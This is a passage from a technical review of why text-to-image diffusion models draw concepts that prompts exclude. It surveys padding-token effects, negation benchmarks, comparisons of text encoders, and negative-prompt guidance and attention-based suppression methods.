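The reason for the redundancy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is simple: it pads prompts by repeating the EOT token. The padding vectors start from the same token as the EOT's, follow the same words and end up almost the same. Repetition gives them a large combined weight in attention. If 72 identical vectors each have a score *s*, the softmax treats them like one vector with a score of

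$$s+\ln 72\approx s+4.28$$

This amplifies everything in the EOT's vector by the same factor, so "without" gets no stronger relative to "glasses", and the object still dominates the summary if it did before.

The padding vectors are not perfect copies of the EOT vector. Zhuang and colleagues found that later ones drift away from it, more for "blue apple" than for "red chair", as if they had lost part of the phrase. When the prompt contains two objects, the padding vectors' attention maps also mix them together. Zhang and colleagues observed faster drift for complex prompts than for their simpler parts. Neither group measured whether "without" fades sooner than "glasses" along the padding. If it does, late padding vectors would push the image more strongly towards the excluded object.

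Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, separated the effect of the EOT from that of its copies. They used 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training picture. They compared the images from before and after each change using a copy-detection score, which is near 1 when two images show the same picture and near 0 when they are unrelated.

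| Change to the vectors | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
| zero the EOT only | 0.95 |
| replace all padding with the EOT's vector | 0.85 |
| zero the words | 0.42 |
| zero the padding | 0.07 |
| zero the EOT and the padding | 0.04 |

Removing the EOT vector alone has almost no effect because its copies in the padding remain. This also helps explain why pictures in the earlier experiment followed the prompt that supplied the EOT vector, since Yi and colleagues also exchanged the padding. Kim and No exchanged only the EOT vector in one example and found no visible effect.

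Memorized prompts are a special case, and the low scores partly reflect that the model stopped copying a particular photograph. For 1,500 ordinary prompts, Kim and No padded with "!" instead of the EOT token and zeroed the one remaining EOT vector. The CLIP score for the match between picture and prompt hardly changed, falling from 0.35 to 0.34. So the word vectors, possibly helped by information the "!" vectors absorb from them, can supply most of what the generator needs from the prompt if the other positions contain something more natural than zeros. The zeros themselves may therefore have caused part of the drop that Yi and colleagues measured after zeroing the closing vectors.

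### Why studies disagree about padding

*Padding Tone* reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL ignore padding, which seems to contradict the findings above. Its method is less disruptive than zeroing. It encodes a sequence that contains only padding, then uses the resulting "clean" vectors to replace either the prompt's word vectors or its padding vectors. The test covered 500 prompts, with ten images per prompt per condition.

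Replacing the padding in Stable Diffusion 2 barely changed the pictures as a group. Their distance from the normal pictures, on a measure called KID, was 0.02. Replacing the words and keeping the padding gave a distance of 31.09, and these pictures matched their prompts only slightly better than pictures made from clean padding alone. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 showed the same pattern at this stage.

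The disagreement is partly about what counts as padding. Li and colleagues and Yi and colleagues group the EOT with the padding, while *Padding Tone* examines it separately. With every other vector replaced, the EOT gave a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In SDXL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. These generators therefore also get a nearly complete summary from the end of the prompt, but in one vector instead of many.

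The padding token explains much of the rest. Kim and No report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads with "!" and that its padding vectors form a separate cluster from the EOT's, whereas in version 1.4 the two merge. *Padding Tone* did not test any 1.x model. The best evidence that the token itself matters is that when Kim and No changed only the padding token in version 1.4, to "!", the similarity to the memorized pictures fell to 0.14, while the match with the prompt stayed at 0.32. However, version 1.4 was trained with EOT padding, so some of the change may come from giving it input it wasn't trained on.

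SDXL fits this explanation less well. Hu and colleagues describe its prompts as padded with EOT tokens, which should fill the padding with copies of the summary, yet *Padding Tone* finds that SDXL ignores the padding. This could be because SDXL's two text encoders pad differently, or its generator may have learned to rely on the first EOT. Changing the padding token separately for each encoder would help test these explanations.

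In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, joint attention changes the text vectors during denoising, so the padding token cannot be the main issue. *Padding Tone* tested this by replacing vectors before every attention block at every step. In FLUX.1, pictures made from the padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full prompt. Most of the information was in the first part of the padding. Pictures made from the prompt's words alone still scored 0.33, so the padding mainly added visual detail. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding conveyed the coziness but not the raccoon.

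| Generator | Padding token | Prompt content in padding before denoising | Effect of padding on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | EOT | high | large |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | "!" | low | almost none |
| SDXL | EOT, according to Hu and colleagues | low | almost none |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | not reported | low | moderate, through joint attention |

Park and colleagues measured the similarity between text and padding vectors by type of generator. It averaged 0.403 for U-Nets, the older design that uses cross-attention, and 0.024 for diffusion transformers, the design of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The highest values were 0.992 and 0.142. The difference must come from the text encoders and their padding tokens, such as CLIP with repeated EOTs versus T5, because the encoder produces these vectors before the generator runs. Park and colleagues don't name the models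 behind each average, and they class SDXL as a diffusion transformer although it is a U-Net, so it is hard to tell which systems the averages describe.

They conclude that the suppression method Li and colleagues built on the end-of-text and padding vectors may not work in newer generators. In FLUX.1, the padding vectors initially contain little information about glasses to remove, and joint attention can add it later from the vector for "glasses".

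## How often generators draw what the prompt excludes

Finding out how often a generator leaves out what a prompt excludes requires counting pictures, not just measuring vectors. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) did this for about 916,000 pictures from six generators in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, using a benchmark called T2I-NSI. On average, excluded concepts were nearly as visible as requested ones.

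### Paired prompts and a sensitivity index

Each item in T2I-NSI is a pair of prompts, one requesting something and the other excluding it. For example, one prompt describes a tiger in a jungle clearing and the other describes the tiger as absent. When the generator allows it, both pictures start from the same random noise, so differences between them should come from the wording.

Three automatic checkers then score how clearly each picture shows the tiger, from 0 to 1. They are CLIP, the question-answering model InstructBLIP and the object detector GroundingDINO. Because such models also handle negation badly, the checkers receive only positive descriptions, such as "lit lamp" for a prompt about an unlit one. The median of the three scores is the concept's presence, *R*, and the negation sensitivity index (NSI) is the difference between the two pictures:

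$$\mathrm{NSI}=R^{+}-R^{-}$$

Here $R^{+}$ is the concept's presence when the prompt requests it, and $R^{-}$ is its presence when the prompt excludes it. If the tiger scores 0.80 when requested and 0.74 when excluded, the index is 0.06. A perfect generator would score 1.

An index near zero is ambiguous, because the generator may have drawn the tiger both times or neither time. Gautam and colleagues therefore also sort the pairs into six classes, counting a presence of 0.7 or more as high and 0.3 or less as low.

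| Class | When requested | When excluded | Three open generators (%) | GPT-Image-1.5 (%) | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | high | low | 0.03–0.29 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| always present | high | high | 13.0–16.9 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| partly suppressed | high | in between | 9.2–12.5 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| always absent | low | low | 0.2–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| inverse | low | high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
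| weakly rendered | below 0.7, no other class | any | 71.8–74.2 | 62.2 | 71.4 |

The three open generators, whose weights anyone can download, had very low indices: 0.038 for FLUX.2 (the klein version), 0.031 for Qwen-Image-2512 and 0.020 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Two commercial systems scored higher, with 0.093 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.090 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Gautam and colleagues first tested the two groups on prompts from different language models, so they also ran the 1,200 pairs used for GPT-Image-1.5 on the open generators. The open generators averaged 0.027 on these pairs, so the gap does not come from the prompts. Midjourney v7, also commercial, did no better than the open generators.

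Inversion, in which the concept appears only when the prompt excludes it, was rare. The checkers found five cases in about 456,000. Few cases could qualify, because the generator must also fail to draw the concept when asked, and only about 0.6% of requested concepts scored low enough to count as failures. But human raters also found only three cases among 600 pairs.

Negated wording could still make the excluded object more likely, despite the lack of inversion. If "without a lamp" had this effect, the lamp would usually appear under both prompts, and the pair would count as "always present". The index has the same limitation, because it compares the exclusion with a request for a lamp, not with a prompt that doesn't mention one.

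### Why the index underrates suppression

When CLIP was the only checker, no open generator scored above 0.0036. CLIP scored most pictures between 0.58 and 0.63 whether or not the excluded concept appeared, so it could barely detect a successful exclusion.

The median of three checkers helps, but it can still hide a success. Suppose InstructBLIP's score for a lamp falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the detector stays at 0.7 and CLIP at 0.6. The median falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. This probably happens often, because InstructBLIP's scores fell by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, while the detector's changed by at most 0.011. CLIP's narrow range also explains the large "weakly rendered" class, because the median reaches 0.7 only if both of the other checkers score at least that high.

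Nine annotators rated pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 for 300 representative pairs, with three ratings per picture and concept. They saw the picture and a positive description, but not the prompt. The annotators judged the excluded concept to be visible in 87.3% of the pictures whose prompts excluded it. The checkers gave a similar figure, 85.3%, but only with a cut-off of 0.5 that Gautam and colleagues chose after looking at the results.

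The human and automatic labels matched on only 42% of individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the mismatches were pairs that the checkers left without a clear label and that people called "always present". People put about 60% of representative pairs in that class, but they also counted more successes than the checkers did (6.2% against 0.5%). The annotators didn't agree closely with each other either, partly because one group of three used the rating scale inconsistently.

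The class shares are therefore unreliable as percentages, and the index is better for comparing generators than for estimating how often they fail. The human figure of 87.3% is a better estimate, but it covers only two generators and prompts that a language model wrote.

### Which exclusions are hardest

T2I-NSI expresses negation in three ways and applies it to five kinds of target. The table gives the index for each.

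| Wording or target | FLUX.2 | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a word with the opposite meaning ("dirty" for "clean") | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| a prefix or suffix ("unlit") | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| a separate negation word ("no streetlights") | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| object | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| attribute | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| relation ("not on the table") | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
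| combination of several things | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| nested negation | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.017 |

All three generators did best with opposites and worst with separate negation words. An opposite such as "dirty" describes something visible, so a generator can draw it without processing a negation. These results support the suggestion that "clean-shaven" excludes a beard better than "without a beard" does, although the best score for opposites is only 0.058.

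Every generator scored lowest on relations, but the order of the other targets differed between generators. Excluding a whole object was the easiest task for FLUX.2 and one of the hardest for the other two. Some of these differences may come from the checkers, which recognise objects more reliably than relations.

### Forbidden colors and positions

In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested forbidden properties instead of absent objects. For "a non-red cup", the picture must show a cup, so a generator cannot pass by leaving the cup out. The benchmark has 4,800 prompts about color, material, position, distance, size and depth. Each prompt contains up to four statements, some of which must be true of the picture and others false. Elfatairy and colleagues ran eleven versions of open generators, with four pictures per prompt.

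Separate programs find the objects, classify their colors and materials, and measure their positions. On 600 pictures, the resulting verdicts agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.72. This was slightly higher than the kappa of 0.66 between one annotator and the other two, although 140 of those pictures had also been used to set the thresholds. For negated statements alone, the verdicts' kappa was 0.56, close to the annotators' 0.60.

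The same study gives a reason to distrust the many other tests that have a model answer questions about the picture. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked questions such as "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", all eight question-answering models agreed less with people, and kappa fell by 0.01 to 0.19.

Nine of the eleven generators did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. The drop was largest for color. The generators gave an object the requested color 85.0% of the time but avoided a forbidden color only 31.3% of the time. Most cups are not red, so a generator that ignored the word "non-red" in a prompt for a non-red cup would probably avoid red more than 31.3% of the time. Naming a color therefore seems to make generators more likely to draw it, even when the prompt forbids it. The evidence is not conclusive, because some prompts forbid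 an object's usual color, which a generator might draw even if the prompt didn't mention it.

Across the benchmark, the most common error was drawing what the prompt excluded, which accounted for 41.5% of failed statements. That works out to about 49% of negated statements. By comparison, the requested property or relation was missing for about 31% of positive statements, or 36% including cases where the measurements were too close to call.

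Negated statements are also easier to pass, because a picture can satisfy them by accident. If a generator draws the same picture for "the backpack is far from the parking meter" and for the version with "not", it passes one of the two prompts whatever it draws. A picture also passes "not in front of" when the programs cannot determine which object is in front. This accounted for 55.5% of the passes for negated depth statements.

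This makes it possible to check whether a generator responds to the negation at all. If it drew the same pictures for both versions, its two pass rates would add up to at most 100%, and to less if some pictures lacked the named objects. The table lists the generators whose text encoders appear earlier, with the sum of the two rates.

| Generator | Text encoder | One positive statement (%) | One negated statement (%) | Sum |
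|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1 | 44.1 | 80.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 | 57.9 | 47.5 | 105.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | Qwen3 | 72.8 | 29.0 | 101.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Mistral 3 | 76.3 | 42.6 | 118.9 |

FLUX.2-dev avoided the forbidden property at least 19 percentage points more often than it would have by ignoring the negation. For FLUX.2-klein-9B, the measured margin is only about two points, but the real margin is larger because some of its pictures must have lacked an object. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than both on negated statements, but it gave objects the requested property only 36.1% of the time, and a generator that often fails to draw red cups on request will often satisfy "a non-red cup".

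### Earlier tests and newer generators

In an earlier and much smaller test, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*) asked 178 people to judge whether pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 fitted prompts such as "a picture of something that is NOT a potato". The share of judgments that the picture fitted did not reliably exceed half for any of the three kinds of prompt, and negation was among the most frequent failures.

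GPT-Image-1.5 still often draws excluded content, but the change since DALL-E 3 is hard to measure because the two tests used different prompts and scoring. The two commercial systems with the best scores on T2I-NSI date from 2025, and neither 2026 benchmark includes FLUX.3 Image Klein. The results may therefore understate how well the newest generators follow exclusions, especially generators that rewrite a prompt before encoding it.

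### How much of the failure comes from CLIP

CLIP cannot be the only cause. FLUX.2-klein encodes prompts with the language model Qwen3 instead of CLIP, yet it scored only 0.038 on T2I-NSI, about twice the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses CLIP.

Park and colleagues' results seem to favor T5 over CLIP. They wrote 480 prompts with six negation words and scored the pictures with TIFA, the question-answering measure on which 1 is best. The scores below are for the unmodified generators. The mean for SDXL is calculated from its six scores.

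| Negation word | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "missing" | 0.142 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.845 |
| "empty" | 0.252 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| "nothing" | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.752 | 0.855 |
| "nobody" | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.909 | 0.805 |
| "without" | 0.166 | 0.405 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| "no" | 0.722 | 0.432 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Mean | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.661 |

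The two generators with only CLIP encoders have the lowest mean scores, and the two that add T5 have the highest. But nearly four-fifths of FLUX.1's lead over Stable Diffusion 3 comes from the word "missing", and the two models have identical scores on "without" and "no". These exact ties suggest that some words had only a few prompts.

The generators also differ in size, training data and how they condition the image on the text, and any of these differences could change how often they draw bread in a bakery.

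The scores for single words are no easier to attribute to the encoder. In CLIP's embedding space, "without" points away from the excluded object slightly more reliably than "no" does, yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.722 with "no" and 0.166 with "without". One likely reason is that the prompts for each word describe different scenes. "Nobody" may score well because it doesn't name an object that the generator could draw. "Missing" and "empty" score badly in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, which is hard to reconcile with T2I-NSI's finding that words with a negative meaning are easier than "no" and "not".

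### Changing only the encoder

Comparing text encoders fairly requires training the same generator several times, each time with a different encoder. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with the design of Stable Diffusion 2 in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They changed only the text encoder and kept the same 46 million training pictures and training procedure. GPT-4o then scored how well each picture matched its prompt, from 0 to 1.

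| Text encoder | Layers that supply the vectors | Negation prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | last | 0.480 | 0.622 |
| T5-XXL | last | 0.599 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B | last | 0.524 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | average of all | 0.630 | 0.769 |
| bge-Gemma2 | last | 0.623 | 0.737 |
| bge-Gemma2 | average of all | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Mistral-7B is a general language model. Bge-Gemma2 is a language model trained further to produce embeddings of whole texts. In the rows marked "average of all", Wang and colleagues normalised the vectors from each layer before averaging them.

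Replacing CLIP with the best alternative encoder raises the negation score from 0.480 to 0.712. However, CLIP trails T5 by 0.119 both on negation and on all prompts together. The gap is wider for prompts that require comparing things (0.195) or telling similar things apart (0.250). So in this experiment CLIP was generally weaker than T5, but not especially so on negation.

Mistral-7B's two results come from the same frozen network. Averaging its layers, instead of using only the last one as is usual, raised the negation score by 0.106, almost as much as replacing CLIP with T5 did. The encoder therefore already contained useful information that the generator didn't get from the last layer alone. Mistral-7B has a causal mask, as CLIP does, so the mask alone does not prevent an encoder from scoring higher than T5.

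Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of CLIP's training method, because the models also differ in size. CLIP's text encoder has 354 million parameters, T5-XXL has 4.7 billion, and the language models have 7 billion or more. Larger models do not always score better on negation, though. Qwen2 scored the same with 7 billion parameters as with 1.5 billion, while a larger Gemma2 model scored 0.544, up from 0.442 for the smaller one.

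Wang and colleagues also had a language model lengthen every test prompt to resemble the training captions. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, so it may not have received the end of some prompts. The rewriting may also have changed the task. For example, one longer prompt says that a dog is not in a sweater and then describes its fluffy white fur, which gives the generator a positive description of a dog without clothes. Finally, the scores depended heavily on guidance strength, possibly more than on the encoder. Wang and colleagues used the same strength for all encoders, which may not have suited them equally well.

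Studies that compare text encoders on prompts in general rank them differently. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), people preferred pictures from a generator with T5-XXL to those from one with CLIP in all 11 categories of prompts. *DiT-Air* (2025) found that a CLIP encoder without a causal mask did better than T5 on most measures. It also did better than the same kind of encoder with the mask. In *i1* (2026), T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5, gave the best results, ahead of a modern CLIP-style encoder and several language models. The ranking seems to depend on which version of each encoder a team uses and how the team trains the generator.

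Replacing the text encoder in a trained generator gives mixed results as well. NegationCLIP clearly helped Stable Diffusion with absent objects, but on NegT2IBench it raised version 1.5's overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, and the runs compared also used different guidance strengths.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, attributes the problem to a wider set of causes: the lack of negation in training data, metrics that reward plausible pictures, and the attention mechanism, which it describes as fundamentally unsuited to logic. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that attention is not the main limit at present. Their generators all used the same cross-attention, but the negation score still rose by almost half when the encoder changed.

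### Objects that belong to the scene

Excluding the same object can give very different results in different prompts, even with the same encoder. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion for "a man without glasses" and ran an object detector on them. The detection score for glasses was 0.819, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses".

Both prompts contain "without glasses", so a general inability to encode "without" cannot explain the difference. The more likely cause is that the generator has learned from its training photographs that glasses are part of what "man" can look like, which is how Li and colleagues explain the glasses in pictures generated from just "a man". If so, removing the contribution of the word "glasses" would not be enough, because the prompt would also have to counteract this association.

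If "a face with glasses" reliably produces glasses, the low score for "a face without glasses" means that "without" has a large effect in that prompt, and that CLIP encodes it well enough when nothing else in the prompt favors the object. Li and colleagues do not report a detection score for "a face with glasses", or for "a man" or "a face" alone. They do show that DeepFloyd-IF, a generator that uses T5 instead of CLIP, also draws glasses for "a man without glasses".

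Park and colleagues explain the bread in "a bakery without bread" similarly, but they place the association in the text embedding. They think the encoder has learned to mix bread and related things, such as cakes and trays, into its representation of a bakery. To illustrate this, they take the embedding of "dentist", which tends to produce men, remove the part that lies along "man" and add "woman", after which the generator draws women.

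The dentist example shows that the generator responds to such an edit, but not where the association came from. Adding "woman" would probably change the picture even if the encoder's vector for "dentist" were neutral and the generator had learned the association from its training pictures. The association between bakeries and bread could come from both the encoder and the generator, because captions often mention the two together and photographs of bakeries usually show bread whether or not the caption mentions it.

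These associations also affect what a benchmark measures. Elfatairy and colleagues note that generators nearly always succeed at "a cup that is not flying", because cups rarely fly in pictures, so they chose properties that the object could plausibly have. This avoids trivial successes but does not measure how often the property would appear if the prompt did not mention it.

A third, neutral prompt that doesn't mention the object would show whether the negation helps. Suppose a lamp appears in 60% of pictures for "a desk without a lamp". If it appears in 80% of pictures for "a desk", the negation has partly worked. If it appears in only 30%, mentioning the lamp raised its frequency more than "without" lowered it, and the user should have left the lamp out of the prompt. T2I-NSI has no neutral prompts, and Elfatairy and colleagues leave them for future work.

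## Negative prompts and attention-based suppression

The sampling formula that subtracts a negative prompt is a variant of classifier-free guidance, which was originally used to make images follow their prompts more closely.

### Classifier-free guidance

Guidance needs a generator that can predict noise both with and without a prompt. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) explain in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* that one network learns both tasks when a random 10% of its training captions are replaced with empty strings.

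Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a noisy picture *x* under the generator, and *p*(*c* | *x*) the probability that *x* fits the prompt *c*. Guidance raises the second probability to a power *s*, which gives the prompt extra weight:

$$p_s(x)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^s,\qquad p(c\mid x)\propto\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

The expression on the right is Bayes' rule. The noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, with the sign reversed. Taking logarithms and then gradients therefore turns the formula into a combination of two noise predictions, $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$ for the user's prompt:

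$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}-\varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

With *s* = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changes.

In an invented example, a single number measures how strongly a prediction pushes the picture towards glasses. The number is 0.1 for the empty prompt and 0.2 for "a man". With *s* = 7.5, the result is 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.85. The prompt doesn't include the word "glasses", but guidance magnifies the slight association between men and glasses.

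### Replacing the empty prompt

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{neg}}+s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}-\varepsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

If the negative prompt "glasses" scores 1.0, the result is 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −5.0, a strong push away from glasses. The encoder only has to represent the concept, because the subtraction does the negation. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", for which Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache. The usual remedy is to put "A mustache" in the negative prompt.

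*VSF* compares the two approaches in one image generator, Qwen-Image, on 200 difficult requests for things without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. The part was absent from 10% of the pictures when the main prompt contained the negation, and from 19% when a separate negative prompt named the part.

Whether a negative prompt works can also depend on the random noise the generator starts from. Desai and Vasconcelos show that the negative prompt "flying" helps keep an airplane on the runway with one starting noise but not with another.

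### When a negative prompt takes effect

At each step, the generator computes its predictions for the positive and negative prompts independently from the same noisy latent, and combines them only by subtraction. The negative prompt "glasses" therefore has little to act on until the positive prompt has produced a face. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, observed this delay in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps per picture. The attention for "glasses" settled on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was the negative prompt.

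Across ten pairs of prompts, attention to nouns in the negative prompt peaked at step 5, relative to attention to the related word in the positive prompt. For adjectives such as "ugly", this relative attention levelled off around step 10, after the object they describe had formed.

Attention shows where a word acts but not whether it removes anything. Ban and colleagues tested removal more directly by applying the negative prompt for only part of the process. In one example, removing the object took about ten steps of negative prompting when it began at step 1, but only about four when it began at step 6. Starting after step 11 did not work, which fits Yi and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion sets the overall shapes early.

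Using a negative prompt only at the start can create the object it is meant to exclude. In one case, a picture had no glasses until Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps. They argue that subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves the object's outline, which the positive prediction then strengthens. Consecutive noise predictions are very similar, so this tendency continues after the negative prompt stops. They measured the strengthening effect on only five pairs of prompts.

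They therefore recommend using the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15. To test this, they generated pictures from 1,000 prompts in each of six caption collections, used GPT-4V to identify objects in the pictures, and generated the pictures again with those objects as negative prompts.

| Negative prompt active | Object removed, GPT-4V (%) | Object removed, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 30 steps | 63.5 | 80.4 |
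| steps 5 to 15 | 54.2 | 65.1 |

The study labels the two conditions the other way round, but the ratios it reports between them fit only the assignment used here. The shorter period removed fewer objects but changed less of the rest of the picture. GPT-4V judged the shorter period's result closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, and human judges did in 88%.

### Adjusting the strength to the picture

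Koulischer and colleagues trace some of these side effects to the constant guidance strength. Pushing away from a concept *c* with a constant strength λ amounts to sampling from

$$p(x)\,/\,p(c\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

This expression keeps rewarding a picture for moving away from the concept. Reducing the probability of a mustache from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%, although a picture at 1% almost certainly has no mustache. The correct target is the distribution of pictures that do not show the concept:

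$$p(x\mid\text{not }c)\propto p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(c\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here the same reduction from 1% to 0.1% changes the second factor only from 0.99 to 0.999. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives a guidance strength that depends on the current picture:

$$\lambda(x,t)=\lambda_0\,\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}$$

With $\lambda_0=1$, the strength is about 0.01 when the concept's probability is 1%, 1 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%. The push is therefore weak in the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, and grows only if the concept starts to appear.

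Estimating *p*(*c* | *x*) is difficult while the picture is still noisy. Koulischer and colleagues update the estimate after every denoising step. In Stable Diffusion, the resulting strength fell to zero when the negative prompt was unrelated to the picture. In a one-dimensional test with exact probabilities, their method reproduced the desired distribution, while ordinary negative prompting failed completely. They caution that the failure may be less severe for real images, which have many more dimensions.

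### The negative prompt as a starting point

The standard formula uses the negative prediction twice. It subtracts the prediction as part of the contrast, but it also adds the prediction as the starting point. Desai and Vasconcelos give the version that follows from the probabilities, which starts from the empty prompt instead:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}-\varepsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

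This version needs three predictions per step. Practitioners found that the two-prediction version gave similar results at a slightly different strength, and it became the default because it is faster.

The choice matters most when the positive prompt already implies the excluded concept, as "a bakery" implies bread. The table extends the invented example, using 1.0 for the negative prompt and 0.1 for the empty one.

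| Excluded concept in the positive prediction | Result starting from the negative prompt | Result starting from the empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.0 | −5.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the contrast is zero and only the starting point remains. The standard formula then returns the prediction for the negative prompt, so the generator draws what the user wanted to avoid. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call this guidance collapse. They show that the guided prediction's distance from its starting point is always *s* times the distance between the positive and negative predictions. If the formula starts from the empty prompt instead, the collapse still happens but the result is neutral.

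They tested the change in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of prompts designed to bypass suppression of unsafe content. With the standard formula, the unwanted content appeared in 18% to 35% of cases. Changing only the starting point reduced this to between 4% and 12%, but increased the time per picture from 5.5 to 6.8 seconds. These prompts differ from ordinary prompts such as "a bakery", so the improvement may differ in size for ordinary exclusions.

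The full method also adjusts the latent whenever the positive and negative predictions are close. In a test with ten object categories, it removed the excluded category almost completely. But an image classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%, so stronger suppression can also damage objects the user asked for.

### Generators that finish in a few steps

Developers have trained some generators to finish a picture in one to eight steps instead of several dozen. These models usually run without classifier-free guidance, so they skip the calculation that would use a negative prompt.

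Adding guidance to such a model works badly. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that the formula assumes the two predictions describe nearly the same picture. Many small steps keep them aligned. A model that needs only a few steps gets most of the way to a finished picture in one step, so the two prompts can lead to different layouts. Subtracting one prediction from the other then produces artifacts instead of removing an object. In an example from *VSF*, a four-step model with the negative prompt "lake" still drew the lake and oversaturated the trees.

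### Subtracting attention outputs

Several methods therefore apply the negative prompt inside the attention layers. Let $Z^+$ be what an image region receives from attention with the positive prompt, and $Z^-$ what it receives with the negative prompt. An early method, NASA (Negative-Away Steer Attention), subtracts one from the other:

$$Z=Z^+-\phi\,Z^-$$

Chen and colleagues found that this distorted FLUX.1-schnell's pictures even at low strengths, because the result can be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Their own method, Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), adds two safeguards. It begins with the same kind of contrast as classifier-free guidance:

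$$\tilde Z=Z^++\phi\,(Z^+-Z^-)$$

It then compares the size of $\tilde Z$ with that of $Z^+$, measuring size as the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $\tilde Z$ is more than τ times as large, NAG shrinks it to that limit. Finally, it mixes the limited vector $\hat Z$ with the original output:

$$Z^{\text{NAG}}=\alpha\,\hat Z+(1-\alpha)\,Z^+$$

*VSF* lists the original settings as φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.125. With these settings, when $\tilde Z$ stays within the limit, the procedure reduces to $Z^++0.5\,(Z^+-Z^-)$, a small push away from $Z^-$.

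NAG improved the match between pictures and prompts in all seven generators that Chen and colleagues tested without guidance. In FLUX.1-schnell, for example, the CLIP score rose from 31.4 to 32.0. But the negative prompt in these tests was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores do not measure how well NAG removes objects.

### Flipping the sign of the values

Value Sign Flip, the method that *VSF* introduces, processes both prompts in one attention operation. It places the negative prompt's keys and values after the positive prompt's, and multiplies the negative values by −α:

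$$Z^{\text{VSF}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+;K^-]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V^+;\,-\alpha V^-]$$

Attention weights still cannot be negative, but the vectors they multiply now push against the concept. If *W* is the share of a region's attention that goes to the positive prompt, the formula is equivalent to

$$Z^{\text{VSF}}=W Z^+-\alpha\,(1-W)\,Z^-$$

The strength therefore varies across the picture. If α is 3.3, a region around the eyes with 25% of its attention on "glasses" receives $0.75\,Z^+-0.83\,Z^-$, while a patch of wall with 3% on that word receives $0.97\,Z^+-0.10\,Z^-$.

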